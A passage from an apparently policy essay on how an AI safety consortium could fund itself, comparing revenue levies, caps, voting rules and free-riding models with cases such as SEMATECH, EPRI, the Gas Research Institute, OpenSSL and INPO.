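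But nothing guarantees that they rise at the same rate. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a count that Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. At 0.05%, that would yield about $360 million, or $90 million per company on average. Within about a year of the proposal, the average would be nearly twice the top of the original range, and the total would cover the invented $50 million budget seven times over. The cost of audits can't justify payments of that size unless audits have become much more expensive too.

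Some of the $725 billion pays for things other than general-purpose AI, such as warehouses, delivery networks and ordinary cloud services. The yield would average at most $50 million per company if AI development accounted for 55% of the spending or less. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether the share is that low, because their accounts don't list capital spending on general-purpose AI separately. The proposal's range seems to assume that the rate applies to all capital spending, which avoids having to define AI spending but would charge Amazon for its warehouses.

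The base also misses developers that rent. If a laboratory trains its models in another company's data centre, the construction cost appears in the landlord's accounts. The landlord would owe the levy, even if it has never built a model, while the laboratory would owe little. Members could count long leases as capital spending, but then they would have to avoid charging both the landlord and the tenant for the same building.

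Koivula and Tlaie don't propose to vary the contribution with a firm's risk. They hope that insurers will eventually do something similar by offering lower premiums to companies that undergo credible assessments, but acknowledge that this is difficult because AI risks are systemic and global.

### Three members over four years

A fixed rate raises too much or too little when revenue and the cost of the work grow at different speeds. Suppose A, B and C together take in $100 billion in the first year, and their revenue doubles in each of the next two years, then halves in the fourth. The cost of their shared work starts at $50 million and grows by 50% a year. It keeps growing in the fourth year because models in use still need testing even when customers spend less.

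The members could pay in three ways:

- Fixed dues: they pay $50 million together every year.
- Rate-first levy: each pays 0.05% of its revenue, whatever the work costs.
- Budget-first apportionment: they set the budget, and each pays budget × (its own revenue ÷ the members' combined revenue).

| Year | Combined revenue | Cost of the work | Balance with fixed dues | Balance with a 0.05% levy | Share of revenue under budget-first apportionment |
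|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 billion | $50 million | 0 | 0 | 0.050% |
| 2 | $200 billion | $75 million | −$25 million | +$25 million | 0.038% |
| 3 | $400 billion | $112.5 million | −$62.5 million | +$87.5 million | 0.028% |
| **Years 1 to 3** | | **$237.5 million** | **−$87.5 million** | **+$112.5 million** | |
| 4 | $200 billion | $168.75 million | −$118.75 million | −$68.75 million | 0.084% |

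With fixed dues, the consortium has to drop more than a third of the planned work over the first three years. The 0.05% levy collects $350 million in that time for work that costs $237.5 million. Budget-first apportionment leaves no surplus or shortfall if the members forecast costs correctly. Under this method, A's bill rises from $30 million to $67.5 million over the three years, but falls by almost half as a share of its revenue.

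The surplus depends on revenue growing faster than costs, which may not happen if developers release many more models or tests become much more expensive. If total costs grew by 150% a year instead of 50%, the same levy would fall $137.5 million short over three years. Choosing a permanent rate today means relying on forecasts of both revenue and cost growth, and nobody can forecast either well.

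In the fourth year, a consortium with fixed dues collects less than a third of what it needs. The levy brings in $100 million, half as much as the year before, and leaves a gap of $68.75 million. The earlier surplus would cover that gap and leave $43.75 million, but only if nobody had spent it. Budget-first apportionment raises the full amount, but the members' combined bill rises by half while their revenue falls by half, so they pay three times as large a share of revenue as in year three.

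A ceiling on that share would reduce the burden on members. If the founding agreement says that no member pays more than 0.06% of its revenue in any year, the ceiling has no effect in the first three years. In the fourth, it limits payments to $120 million, so the consortium has to take the other $48.75 million from a reserve or cut its work. Without the ceiling, members would owe only 0.084% of revenue, which they could certainly afford. They might still refuse to pay, since firms that have just lost half their revenue tend to look for spending to cut.

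Budget-first apportionment needs a rule for bad forecasts too. If the second year's work costs $90 million instead of the planned $75 million, the consortium can bill members for the extra $15 million in the same proportions, $9 million to A, $4.5 million to B and $1.5 million to C. Members also have a reason to keep the budget low, because rejecting a project directly reduces their bills. Under a rate-first levy, rejecting a project saves them nothing that year, so they have less reason to question it. Starting from the budget still seems better for a consortium whose revenues double yearly, because members have to agree on the work before the consortium collects the money.

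The shares shift when members' revenues grow at different rates. Suppose A and C double their revenue in the second year while B's stays flat, and the budget rises by half. B's share falls from 30% to 18%, and its payment falls from $15 million to about $13 million despite the larger budget. A pays about $53 million instead of the $45 million it would owe if B's revenue had also doubled.

### Floors and caps at SEMATECH

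SEMATECH, a research consortium that 14 American chip makers formed in 1987, charged each member 1% of its semiconductor sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million a year (Irwin and Klenow, 1996, *High-tech R&D subsidies*). Several members, including IBM and Hewlett-Packard, also made computers, but those sales didn't count. The rate was twenty times the 0.05% in the example above. The US government roughly matched the members' payments.

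*SEMATECH Revisited* (Flamm and Wang, 2003) instead describes the maximum as 15% of the privately funded part of the budget. That part was $100 million until the mid-1990s, so both versions gave a maximum of $15 million. They differ once the budget changes, because only the percentage cap changes with it.

The floor and the cap both favoured large firms. A company with $50 million in chip sales would have owed 2% of them, while one with $5 billion would have owed 0.3%. Executives of smaller chip makers such as Cypress Semiconductor complained that they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers to work at SEMATECH's site in Texas for a year or more. Before the launch, Tech Monitor reported that the industry association had first hoped for 20 to 30 members contributing a total of $125 million a year. Dues set as a percentage of revenue bring in the expected sum only if the expected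 firms join.

There is still a good argument for a minimum contribution. Irwin and Klenow point out that members who can choose their own payment will contribute next to nothing and rely on the others' research. Similarly, in economic models that Flamm and Wang review, firms that run a joint venture without agreeing on contributions get less useful research than firms that don't cooperate at all, while firms that commit to contributions jointly get the most. Flamm and Wang warn that SEMATECH fits neither model well.

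A sensible minimum contribution for an AI developer is the cost of serving it. A start-up that has trained a powerful model but sold nothing would pay the $750,000 per model for computing, and would share the other costs only once it had revenue. For a firm with $200 million in revenue, a flat minimum of $1 million would amount to 0.5%, ten times the rate that A pays in the first year.

Caps need more care when revenue grows quickly. Suppose the 0.05% levy is capped at $30 million per member. A reaches the cap in the first year, B in the second, and C would reach it in the fourth if revenue kept doubling. The consortium collects $70 million in the second year and $80 million in the third, less than the work costs in either year. From the fourth year, all three members would pay $30 million a year each indefinitely, which amounts to fixed dues.

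A percentage cap avoids this but moves costs onto smaller members. If A pays at most 45% of the first year's $50 million, its bill falls from $30 million to $22.5 million, and the bills of B and C each rise by 37.5%. The members may accept that in return for depending less on A, whose departure would otherwise remove 60% of the income. The percentage also has to suit the number of members. SEMATECH could use a 15% cap because it had 14 members, but three members paying at most 15% each would cover less than half the budget.

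Some trade associations set dues by revenue band instead of charging an exact percentage. SEMI (2019), an association for the electronics supply chain, does this, as does SEAJ, which represents makers of chip equipment in Japan. According to SEAJ's *Membership Fees*, a company with sales of up to 3 billion yen pays 516,000 yen a year, and one with sales of 40 billion to 70 billion yen pays 3,732,000 yen. The upper limit of the higher band is about 23 times that of the lower one, but the fee is only about seven times as large. Bands let members keep their exact revenue private, but a firm's fee jumps by 79% when its sales pass 3 billion yen. A developer that doubles its revenue every year would also soon reach the highest band, where its dues would stop growing.

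### Averaging over several years

Members can smooth their payments by basing them on average revenue over the last three years, or since the consortium began if it is younger than that. In the example, a 0.05% levy on average revenue would collect $50 million, $75 million and about $117 million in the first three years, almost exactly what the work costs. It would collect $133 million in the fourth year, leaving a gap of about $35 million instead of $69 million.

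The close match is a coincidence. If revenue doubled in the fourth year instead of halving, the averaged levy would bring in $233 million for work that costs about $169 million. Averaging delays a surplus but can't prevent one if revenue keeps growing faster than costs.

Averaging also means that members pay dues in bad years based partly on their revenue in good ones. Suppose C's revenue halves in year four while A's and B's hold steady. Under budget-first apportionment, C's share of the bill drops from 10% to about 5% if the consortium uses current revenue, but only to about 8% if it uses a three-year average. The higher share could push a struggling member out. In the late 1990s, Samsung and LG left a SEMATECH programme that was open to foreign firms, and a SEMATECH executive attributed this to their financial difficulties, according to Semiconductor Digest. SEMATECH kept its dues secret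 by then, but the budget of about $80 million for 15 companies implies an average of roughly $5 million each. A consortium could average revenue by default and let a member whose revenue has fallen sharply switch to the current year's figure.

### Why some members left SEMATECH

The first companies to leave SEMATECH did so more because of how it spent the money than because of the formula. LSI Logic and Micron Technology announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris Corporation followed a year later. According to Irwin and Klenow, all three complained that SEMATECH had moved away from developing processes for advanced chips and towards giving money to equipment companies. Spending on projects with equipment makers had indeed grown, from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million of the $233 million budget in 1991.

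Most members stayed, and after the government subsidy ended in 1996 they paid more than they had before. Flamm and Wang take this as the clearest sign that the members found SEMATECH worthwhile. Intel, which paid about $17 million a year, believed that SEMATECH had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. Developers can't count on the same commitment to a safety consortium, because a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons protects the public but does little to lower its funder's production costs.

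### Whether members cut their own work

A consortium that collects the right amount may still add less safety work than its budget suggests, if members pay their dues by cutting their own safety work. Irwin and Klenow tested for this effect at SEMATECH by comparing research spending as a share of sales at 71 American firms between 1970 and 1993, six of which had been SEMATECH members. They adjusted for each firm's usual level, its age and industry-wide changes from year to year. They estimated that SEMATECH led its members to spend about $300 million a year less on research, dues included, or about 9% of the industry's research spending.

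The $300 million estimate is shaky, though its direction is plausible. When Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data, they couldn't reproduce many of the results. They found that the paper had swapped two sets of regressions and reported one effect as a fall of about one percentage point when the correct figure was a hundredth of a point. Twelve of the 71 firms weren't directly involved in making semiconductors. Flamm and Wang added firms and five more years of data, but their own estimates were imprecise and changed with the choice of firms and years. They concluded that SEMATECH probably reduced its members' research spending "somewhat".

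A fall in spending isn't necessarily bad. Irwin and Klenow interpret it as a sign that members stopped duplicating one another's research. If six developers each planned to spend $6 million on similar tests but share one instead, their combined spending falls from $36 million to $6 million, and each still has a test. A fall would be a problem if a developer moved staff away from guarding its model weights because it now paid into a consortium, since the shared budget doesn't cover that work. Members could tell which is happening by reporting each year how many staff they have in security, monitoring and evaluation, and which in-house tests the shared ones have replaced.

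### How many votes a large payer should have

In the example, A pays 60% of the budget and will probably want a matching say in how the consortium spends it. If votes are proportional to payments, A decides everything alone, and B and C pay for A's plans. Smaller firms had a similar worry about SEMATECH, where larger members reputedly had more influence over the research, according to Irwin and Klenow.

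Equal votes cause the opposite problem. WSTS, an organisation that collects chip-sales statistics, gives every regular member full voting rights and one seat on its committee, according to its membership page. That suits a body that mainly exchanges data. But in a consortium with a large budget, B and C could together approve a $10 million project that only they wanted, and A would have to pay $6 million of it.

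With three members and simple majorities, either A has more than half the votes and decides alone, or it has less than half and any two members can outvote the third. Adjusting the weights, for example by capping A at 45%, can only switch between these two outcomes. A double majority would be a compromise. If a budget needs the support of two of the three members and also of members who pay more than half the money, A can block a proposal but needs B or C to pass one. Because A could still hold up the whole budget, the members could agree that if no budget passes, last year's continues, adjusted for the number of models due for testing.

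A large payer has a fair claim to a say over the total budget, because it provides most of the money. It has a much weaker claim to decide which models the evaluators examine, since the biggest developer may well have the models that most need examining. Extra votes for large payers would also make it harder to win over firms outside the group. The objection of Cohere's Aidan Gomez, The Straits Times reported, is about who writes the rules, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules protect, not about guardrails as such. Votes in proportion to revenue would give the largest companies control of all three.

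## Keep members paying when each gains from paying less

Even with a fair formula for dividing the bill, members can free-ride by leaving or by pressing for lower dues. A simple model gives a rough idea of how much members would pay if payment were voluntary, and which members would pay.

### Voluntary payment stops at the largest stake

Suppose five developers benefit from the same safety work, and together they spend G million dollars a year on it. Each firm values the total at a × ln(G), where ln is the natural logarithm and a is the firm's stake in the work. The five stakes are 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5. Under this formula, every doubling of the budget is worth the same amount to a firm, so each extra dollar helps less than the one before. One more dollar is worth a/G dollars to the firm.

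If the five firms acted as one company, they would keep spending until another dollar brought them a combined benefit of one dollar. They would therefore spend $100 million, the point where (40 + 30 + 15 + 10 + 5)/G = 1. A firm acting alone counts only its own benefit and stops when a/G = 1. The firm with a stake of 40 is willing to pay until the total reaches $40 million. At that point another dollar is worth 75 cents to the next-largest firm and 12.5 cents to the smallest, so none of the other four contributes. The total is $40 million instead of $100 million, and the largest firm pays all of it.

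Mancur Olson made the general argument in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Olson and Richard Zeckhauser applied it to NATO in *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (1966) and found that larger allies tended to spend a larger share of their national income on defence. Bergstrom, Blume and Varian put the theory in its standard form in *On the private provision of public goods* (1986). They proved that, under very weak assumptions, there is exactly one outcome in which no contributor can gain by changing only its own payment.

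The largest firm pays for all the work but ends up with less than a smaller firm that pays nothing. Its benefit from $40 million of work is 40 × ln(40), or about $148 million, which leaves $108 million after it has paid. The firm with a stake of 30 gets $111 million.

Raising the total to $100 million would add about $92 million of benefit for $60 million of cost, so the five firms together would gain $32 million a year. But if each firm pays in proportion to its stake, the largest would gain more than the full $32 million, because it pays $40 million whether or not the others contribute. The firm with a stake of 10 would pay $10 million for extra benefits worth $9.2 million, so it would do slightly better by staying out and letting the largest firm pay for everything. The same is true of the other three.

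The largest firm can solve this by paying $50 million. The other four then pay $50 million between them, five-sixths of what they would pay under proportional shares. The largest firm is still about $27 million better off than if it paid alone, and the firm with a stake of 10 is about $0.8 million better off. So a large member may have to pay somewhat more than its share of the benefit to get an agreement, but it should still want one.

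### Revenue, rivalry and public money

This model doesn't include revenue. If all five firms double their revenue and their stakes stay the same, the largest still stops at $40 million. Growth raises voluntary payments only if it raises what a firm stands to lose from an accident, including an accident at a rival. That could happen if regulators responded to one developer's accident by suspending every developer's models, since a bigger firm would have more sales to lose. But if customers moved from the careless developer to its competitors, a competitor might have little to fear.

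The shortfall doesn't close even when stakes grow. If all five firms' stakes double, voluntary payments rise to $80 million and the best total rises to $200 million, so the gap grows from $60 million to $120 million. If only the smallest firm's stake doubles, voluntary payments don't change.

Rivalry makes this problem worse. Suppose each firm counts a dollar of benefit to a rival as a loss of 10 cents to itself, because a stronger rival takes some of its customers. The largest firm's four rivals have stakes totaling 60, so its own effective stake falls from 40 to 34, and it stops paying at $34 million. The smallest firm's stake falls from 5 to −4.5, so it would rather nobody did the work. This effect is probably weak for a test of whether a model helps with biological weapons, since few customers choose a model on that basis. It is likely stronger for work that makes models more reliable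 or helps a lagging firm meet a standard the leader already meets.

Money from a government or foundation can replace money that firms would have paid. If a government gives the five firms' project $20 million, the largest firm cuts its payment from $40 million to $20 million, and the total stays the same. A $60 million grant would replace that firm's entire payment and raise the total by only $20 million.

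A matching grant works better than a lump sum. If the government adds a dollar for every dollar that firms pay, each private dollar buys two dollars' worth of work, and the largest firm keeps paying until the total reaches $80 million. In this model, $40 million of public money doubles the work when given as a match but adds nothing when given as a lump sum. Actual displacement may differ from the model's. Barbieri and Malueg show that when contributors have private information, a public dollar can displace less than one private dollar, exactly one, or more than one.

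### Two energy institutes lose their common interest

The American electricity industry founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) in 1972. Congress was considering a federal research body funded by a tax on electricity bills, and the industry offered EPRI as an alternative, according to National Academies Press' *Prioritization and Decision Making In Technology Development*. Utilities paid dues under a formula based on their customers, output and revenue, and every member could use all the results. At EPRI's peak, its members had about 90% of the country's generating capacity.

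Paying was easy for the member utilities because regulators let them recover research costs from their customers. Each utility also had a monopoly in its own territory, so a discovery that helped one didn't hurt the others. The members paid $303 million in 1984, according to the EPRI Journal (1985).

In the 1990s federal and state governments began to open the electricity industry to competition. Contributions to EPRI fell from $424 million in 1994 to $300 million in 1996, in constant prices, according to *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. Of the 80 companies GAO contacted, 12 left EPRI in those two years, and most of the others stayed but paid less. The companies also moved their research towards projects that would give them a competitive advantage within a few years. According to *Research Support for the Power Industry*, in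 Issues in Science and Technology, electricity and gas companies cut basic research by two-thirds between 1995 and 1996, although they spent more on development.

EPRI's managers told a member of a National Academies committee in 1997 that the utilities had largely lost their common interest, because an improvement might be worth more to a competitor than to the firm that helped pay for it.

The Gas Research Institute (GRI) lost its funding even though it came from a compulsory charge. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approved the charge, which applied to gas that moved through interstate pipelines. GAO noted that once pipelines had to compete, a company that discounted its rates to keep a customer could also pass less money to GRI. FERC proposed a permanent charge for GRI's core programmes in 1997, but opposition forced a compromise that phased the charge out over seven years.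 The first figure in the table comes from FERC's *Gas Research Institute; Notice of Annual Application* (1997), and the others come from Oil & Gas Journal's *FERC OKs new GRI funding agreement* (1998).

| Year | Industry funding for GRI |
|---|---|
| 1997 | $170 million |
| 1998 | $164 million |
| 1999 | $132 million |
| 2000 | $98 million |
| 2001 | up to $70 million |
| 2002 to 2004 | up to $60 million a year |
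| From 2005 | voluntary |

GRI's successor, the Gas Technology Institute, asked for a new charge of $48 million a year from 2005. *GTI debates* (Lorenzetti, 2004) reports that gas distributors supported the charge and put its cost at 67 cents a year per household. Gas producers and industrial customers opposed it, and the producers complained that the institute had neglected exploration and production. As with the firms that left SEMATECH, the dispute was at least partly about what the money bought. The institute argued that it was a separate organisation and that the 1998 compromise didn't bind it. FERC rejected both the argument and the charge in its *Order on Application for Advance Approval of a Research and Development Program* (2004).

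AI developers have been rivals from the start and have never had regulated prices or separate territories, so they won't repeat the utilities' change from monopolies to competitors. Their rivalry may help explain why their pooled budget is so small. Much of the two institutes' work also lowered costs or improved products, so it could strengthen a competitor in a way that a safety test usually doesn't. The utilities' experience is still a useful warning of how quickly contributions can fall. EPRI lost nearly 30% of its contributions in two years, even though most of its members stayed.

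### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a free software library that encrypts internet traffic, and in 2014 more than half of the world's web servers relied on it. On 7 April that year, researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a flaw that let attackers read data from the servers' memory. Steve Marquess, who raised money for the project, wrote in *economics of free software* (2014) that its foundation usually received about $2,000 a year in donations. The rest of its income came from support contracts and consulting, and it had never taken in more than $1 million in a year. Millman reported in *OpenSSL founder warns more support and funding needed to prevent another Heartbleed* that, according to Marquess, the project had one full-time worker and needed at least six.

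Companies that had used the library free for years offered money within weeks. On 24 April the Linux Foundation announced the Core Infrastructure Initiative, to which 13 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Facebook, each pledged $100,000 a year for three years, according to Digital Trends. By the end of May the initiative had raised $5.4 million for OpenSSL and other neglected projects, according to InternetNews' *Linux Foundation Core Infrastructure Initiative Funding Hits $5.4 Million* (2014).

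OpenSSL's share paid for two full-time developers for three years and for a security audit. OpenSSL (2023) describes the money as welcome but only a stopgap. Later sponsorship was never stable enough to hire people. The project solved this by selling support contracts to each customer separately, which became its main source of income from 2020. In 2023 it had just over 70 contracts, which paid for eight full-time consultants. By 2025 the company that sells the contracts had 21 staff and took no donations or sponsorship, according to OpenSSL Corporation (2026).

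AI developers contributed to this kind of funding on a larger scale in 2026. On 17 March the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. The grants add up to slightly more than the AI Safety Fund has raised in total.

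The reason was that AI tools had become so good at finding flaws in software that the volunteers who maintain free projects couldn't keep up with the reports, according to AWS. The developers use that software themselves, and their own products were adding to the reports. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, warned in the announcement that grants alone wouldn't solve the problem. The announcement promises no further payments.

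### Why more than one firm pays

Several companies paid in each of these cases, whereas in the model only the firm with the largest stake pays. Thirteen companies paid after Heartbleed, and at least four paid into the AI Safety Fund. The seven donors named in 2026 represent five companies, since Microsoft owns GitHub and Google owns DeepMind. AWS says it is giving $2.5 million, exactly a fifth of the total, so the five may be giving equal amounts.

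*On the Voluntary and Involuntary Provision of Public Goods* (Bernheim, 1986) disputes the assumption behind the prediction, that contributors care about their own payments only because of what they add to the total. Bernheim shows that this assumption has untenable implications and that economists need to look again at why people give. For companies, reputation is an obvious candidate. A firm looks bad if it is missing from a list of 13 donors after a famous security failure, and $100,000 is a cheap way to avoid that. But if reputation is the motive, a firm will pay only what it takes to get on the list, however much the work costs, which is consistent with the identical round sums.

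Firms also deal with one another repeatedly, so a member that stops paying this year may face retaliation next year. This threat is weaker for small members. Under the agreement in which the largest firm pays $50 million, the firm with a stake of 10 pays $8.3 million. If it stops, it gains about $7.5 million in the year before the others react. If they then let the total fall back to $40 million, the firm is about $0.8 million a year worse off than if it had stayed. Those losses would take nine years to outweigh the gain, and few AI developers can plan that far ahead. The largest firm would gain $22 million in the year it stopped paying and lose $27 million in every later year, so it has a much better reason to stay.

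Having few members also helps because three or five firms can easily see who has paid. But each departure takes away a larger share of the income. When one of EPRI's hundreds of utilities left, the others hardly noticed, whereas a consortium of three could lose 60% of its income in one day if a member left.

### Contracts that outlast a bad year

A multi-year contract prevents a member from cutting its dues as soon as it needs the money elsewhere. The Core Infrastructure Initiative had commitments like this, which gave OpenSSL three years to find other income. But the companies made them at the same time and for the same period, while Heartbleed was in the news, so any renewals would also come up together, long after the publicity had faded.

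Members can avoid that with rolling commitments. Each year, every member commits its dues for the third year ahead, so a firm that decides to leave still owes two more years. If the member that pays 60% of a $50 million budget gives notice, the consortium has two years to replace $30 million or shrink in an orderly way. The contract should set a formula for dues and a maximum payment, since nobody can know the right sum three years in advance.

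OpenAI's best-known safety pledge had none of these protections. In July 2023 the company promised a new team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to work on how to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had resigned. One leader, Jan Leike, wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leadership had repeatedly turned down its requests.

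The pledge covered OpenAI's own research, so rivals weren't relying on it to fund shared work. But it shows what can happen when nobody outside a company can check or enforce its promise. OpenAI published no yearly schedule, so for the first few years it was hard to tell whether it was late. A consortium should ask for quarterly instalments and have an outside accountant confirm that they arrived.

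### Payment that depends on what others pay

Members can also agree that each will pay only as long as the others do. Suppose the five firms spend $100 million in proportion to their stakes, and the firm with a stake of 10 cuts its $10 million payment by a tenth. If the others keep paying in full, it saves $1 million and loses benefits worth about $0.1 million. If the agreement lets every other member cut its payment by a tenth too, the total falls to $90 million, and the firm loses benefits worth slightly more than the $1 million it saves.

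The rule works only if members would carry it out, which would mean cancelling $9 million of other firms' safety work to punish one firm for not paying $1 million. They would probably find a reason not to. As a gentler penalty, members could hold back the matching money for, say, 90 days and release it when the late payer catches up. They could also apply the rule only to new projects, so that a dispute over dues never stops testing of a model about to be released.

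Whether a gift helps also depends on its conditions. The model predicts that if Anthropic, for example, gave a consortium $50 million with no conditions, other developers would use the gift as an excuse to pay nothing. A promise to match the other members' payments dollar for dollar would give them a reason to pay.

### Thresholds with refunds

For a single project, the consortium can set a funding target and return all the money if pledges fall short. If five of the six firms that would each gain $2 million from a $6 million test have pledged $1 million each, the sixth decides whether the test gets built. By refusing, it would lose $2 million to save $1 million. The refund also means that no firm has to worry about paying for a test that the others abandon.

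The sixth firm might still offer only $200,000 and wait for the others to cover the rest, since they would rather do that than lose the test. If each firm waits for another to pay more, they may miss the deadline. If pledges stop at $5.8 million, everyone knows that the consortium would be foolish to return the money.

In laboratory experiments published in 1998, Melanie Marks and Rachel Croson compared three rules for handling contributions above a funding target. Under the first, the excess was lost. Under the second, it was returned to contributors in proportion to their payments, and under the third, it paid for more of the shared good. People contributed most under the third rule, which suggests a consortium should say in advance which extra tests it will run if pledges exceed the target. But the participants were individuals playing for small sums, and companies that negotiate through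 lawyers may behave differently.

Thresholds make sense for things that are useless when half finished, such as test suites, but not for a yearly testing budget. That budget has no natural target, and 95% of the money buys about 95% of the tests.

### What to withhold from firms that don't pay

EPRI responded to its losses in the 1990s by letting each member company choose which projects to fund. Companies that didn't pay for a project didn't get its results. This ended free-riding on those projects, and it probably made the research more useful, since EPRI had worried in the 1980s that only about 10% of results in some areas came into wide use within a few years. But only about 10% of the companies still supported most of the programme. Long-term and risky projects attracted too few funders, so EPRI's board reserved about 12% of the budget for them.

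An AI safety consortium can't copy this directly, because keeping a biological-weapons test from a developer that didn't pay would make everyone less safe. OpenSSL's approach fits better because anyone can use the library and only support costs money. A consortium could publish its test methods where that is safe, charge outsiders more than members for running the tests, and give members a say in which tests come next. Its response team could promise to start work sooner for members, and bill outsiders after an incident rather than refuse them help.

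A consortium that depends on selling services will spend more of its time on whatever paying developers need for their own compliance. Many of OpenSSL's customers, for example, wanted support for outdated versions, or a certificate showing that their products met a US government standard for encryption. The consortium therefore still needs dues to fund the work that nobody will buy.

### Pressure from insurers and peers

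American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the Three Mile Island accident. INPO's inspectors visit each plant and rate it. The chief executives of the other operators see the ratings, though the public doesn't, and a bad rating embarrasses an operator in front of its peers. Every operator of a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO and pays it dues.

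Insurance discourages nuclear plant operators from leaving the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer that the operators own, requires them to belong to INPO and considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. An operator that stopped paying its INPO dues would risk losing its cover, and US rules require it to insure against damage at its own plant.

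This remedy is the strongest, and the hardest for AI developers to copy. In 1979 the nuclear operators weren't competing for customers, so they could be frank with one another. They also believed that another bad accident anywhere could close all their plants, which gave each of them a large stake in the others' safety. AI developers have no comparable duty to insure themselves, and a rich one can go without insurance. Large customers might partly take the insurer's place. If banks and hospitals refused to buy from developers outside the consortium, a firm that left would lose sales as well as goodwill.

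### Pledges of shares

Developers can give shares instead of promising cash. Once a company has given the shares away, it no longer has to find the money in each year's budget, and the gift gains value as the company does. If Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, 0.1% of its shares is worth $1.5 billion. A consortium could spend 4% of that each year, or $60 million, which is more than the hypothetical $50 million budget.

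Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, announced in October 2026, is the largest pledge of this kind by an AI developer, but it is a weak model for a shared safety budget because Anthropic would own the fund and so effectively keep control of the shares. Sultan and Shah report in *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new public benefit fund* that the initial 5%, together with earlier pledges, would bring the total for public purposes to roughly 20% of Anthropic's shares.

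The fund isn't reserved for safety work either. According to Business Today's *Anthropic commits 5% of its shares to public benefit fund*, Anthropic regards its safety research as part of its business and is keeping it there, because the research has commercial value as well as public benefits. The company has said the fund might, for example, donate to non-profits or make direct payments to people whom AI puts out of work. It hasn't said who will run the fund, when money will start to flow, or how far the company's value must rise before the board may add more shares.

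A share pledge can keep a consortium going only if it is irrevocable and the consortium or an independent trust owns the shares. The owner also has to sell many of them early, because a serious AI accident would probably push down the price of every developer's shares just when the response team needed money. If the price halved, the $60 million a year would become $30 million. But shares are difficult to sell while a company is private, and early owners usually have to wait some months after a listing.

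### Early signs of underfunding

A consortium seldom runs out of money suddenly. Several things tend to happen earlier, and most of them are easy to watch for:

- **Members stay but pay less.** Most of the utilities that cut their payments to EPRI in the 1990s remained members, so a steady membership list is little comfort.
- **The formula stops growing.** The EPRI Journal (1984) was already predicting resistance to a significant increase in dues, a decade before the fall.
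- **Members want to choose their projects.** This can be a reasonable request, but it often means that they no longer see the whole programme as worth paying for.
- **Long-term work shrinks first.** Energy companies cut basic research while they spent more on development.
- **Exceptions multiply.** GRI lost income each time a pipeline company discounted its rates.
- **Help arrives as staff time instead of cash.** Most of OpenSSL's code came from people whose employers paid them to write it, as OpenSSL (2023) found, yet sponsors' money was too unstable to hire anyone.
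- **Experts spend their time looking for money.** Marquess wanted OpenSSL's developers to be able to work on the software without having to "hustle commercial work".

In a growing industry, rising income can hide underpayment by members. Suppose a consortium's cash dues grow from $50 million to $60 million while the number of models it has to test grows from 12 to 18. Its income has risen by a fifth, but the money per model has fallen from $4.2 million to $3.3 million. Some of that fall is harmless, because the cost of building a test suite doesn't rise with the number of models. But if the number of attempts per test task is also falling, the members are paying too little.

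## See how a surplus gets captured

The Frontier Model Forum takes in about $3 million a year, but a levy on revenue could quickly leave a safety consortium with more money than it needs. In the example with members A, B and C, a rate of 0.05% collected $112.5 million more than the work cost within three years. Members, managers and grantees can all find uses for that much money, including some that have little to do with safety.

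### Why each member asks for too much

Suppose six members each propose a project for the consortium to fund. A project that costs x million dollars is worth 10 × ln(x) million dollars to the member that proposes it and nothing to the others. One more dollar spent on it is worth 10/x dollars to that member.

A member that paid for its own project would stop spending at $10 million, where another dollar brings one dollar of benefit. But if the consortium splits every bill equally, the member pays only a sixth of the cost, so it wants to keep spending until 10/x = 1/6, or x = $60 million. The six requests then total $360 million, instead of the $60 million that members would spend if each paid for its own project.

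If the consortium approves all of them, every member loses. With $10 million projects, each member pays $10 million for a benefit of about $23 million and comes out $13 million ahead. With $60 million projects, each member pays $60 million for a benefit of only $41 million. But no member can do better by asking for less on its own. A member that cuts its request from $60 million to $10 million gives up about $18 million of benefit and saves only $8 million in dues.

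*The Political Economy of Benefits and Costs* (Weingast, Shepsle and Johnsen, 1981) derives this result for legislatures, where a local project benefits one district but taxpayers everywhere share the cost. Overspending grows with the number of claimants, because each one's share of the cost shrinks. Three members in the same position would ask for $30 million each, a total of $90 million when the efficient total is $30 million.

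The result also depends on members approving one another's requests, which is harder when the budget is tight. A consortium with $60 million has to refuse $300 million of the $360 million requested, so members have a reason to scrutinize one another's proposals. With $200 million, it can give each member $33 million, and the last dollar spent on each project is worth 30 cents to the member that wanted it.

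### When members can't get the money back

If the consortium returns unspent money or uses it to lower next year's dues, each of the six members gives up about 17 cents for every dollar the consortium spends. If it can do neither, members give up nothing, and each would ask for the entire fund because the value of another dollar of spending, 10/x, never falls to zero.

Non-profits are often in this position. Core, Guay and Verdi (2006) explain in *Agency Problems of Excess Endowment Holdings in Not-for-Profit Firms* that a non-profit can't distribute profits to the people who control it, and has no practical way to return unneeded money to its donors. The ban on distributing profits stops members from paying themselves out of the fund, the crudest form of capture. It also makes them prefer a poor project to none, because they can't take the unspent money. Carrying the money forward weakens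 that preference only if members expect it to pay for later work they value.

### Claims that grow faster than the windfall

Members may even raise their claims by more than the extra money. *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999) shows how this can happen in a country with weak legal and political institutions and several powerful groups. Each group can use the government budget to take what it wants of the country's capital.

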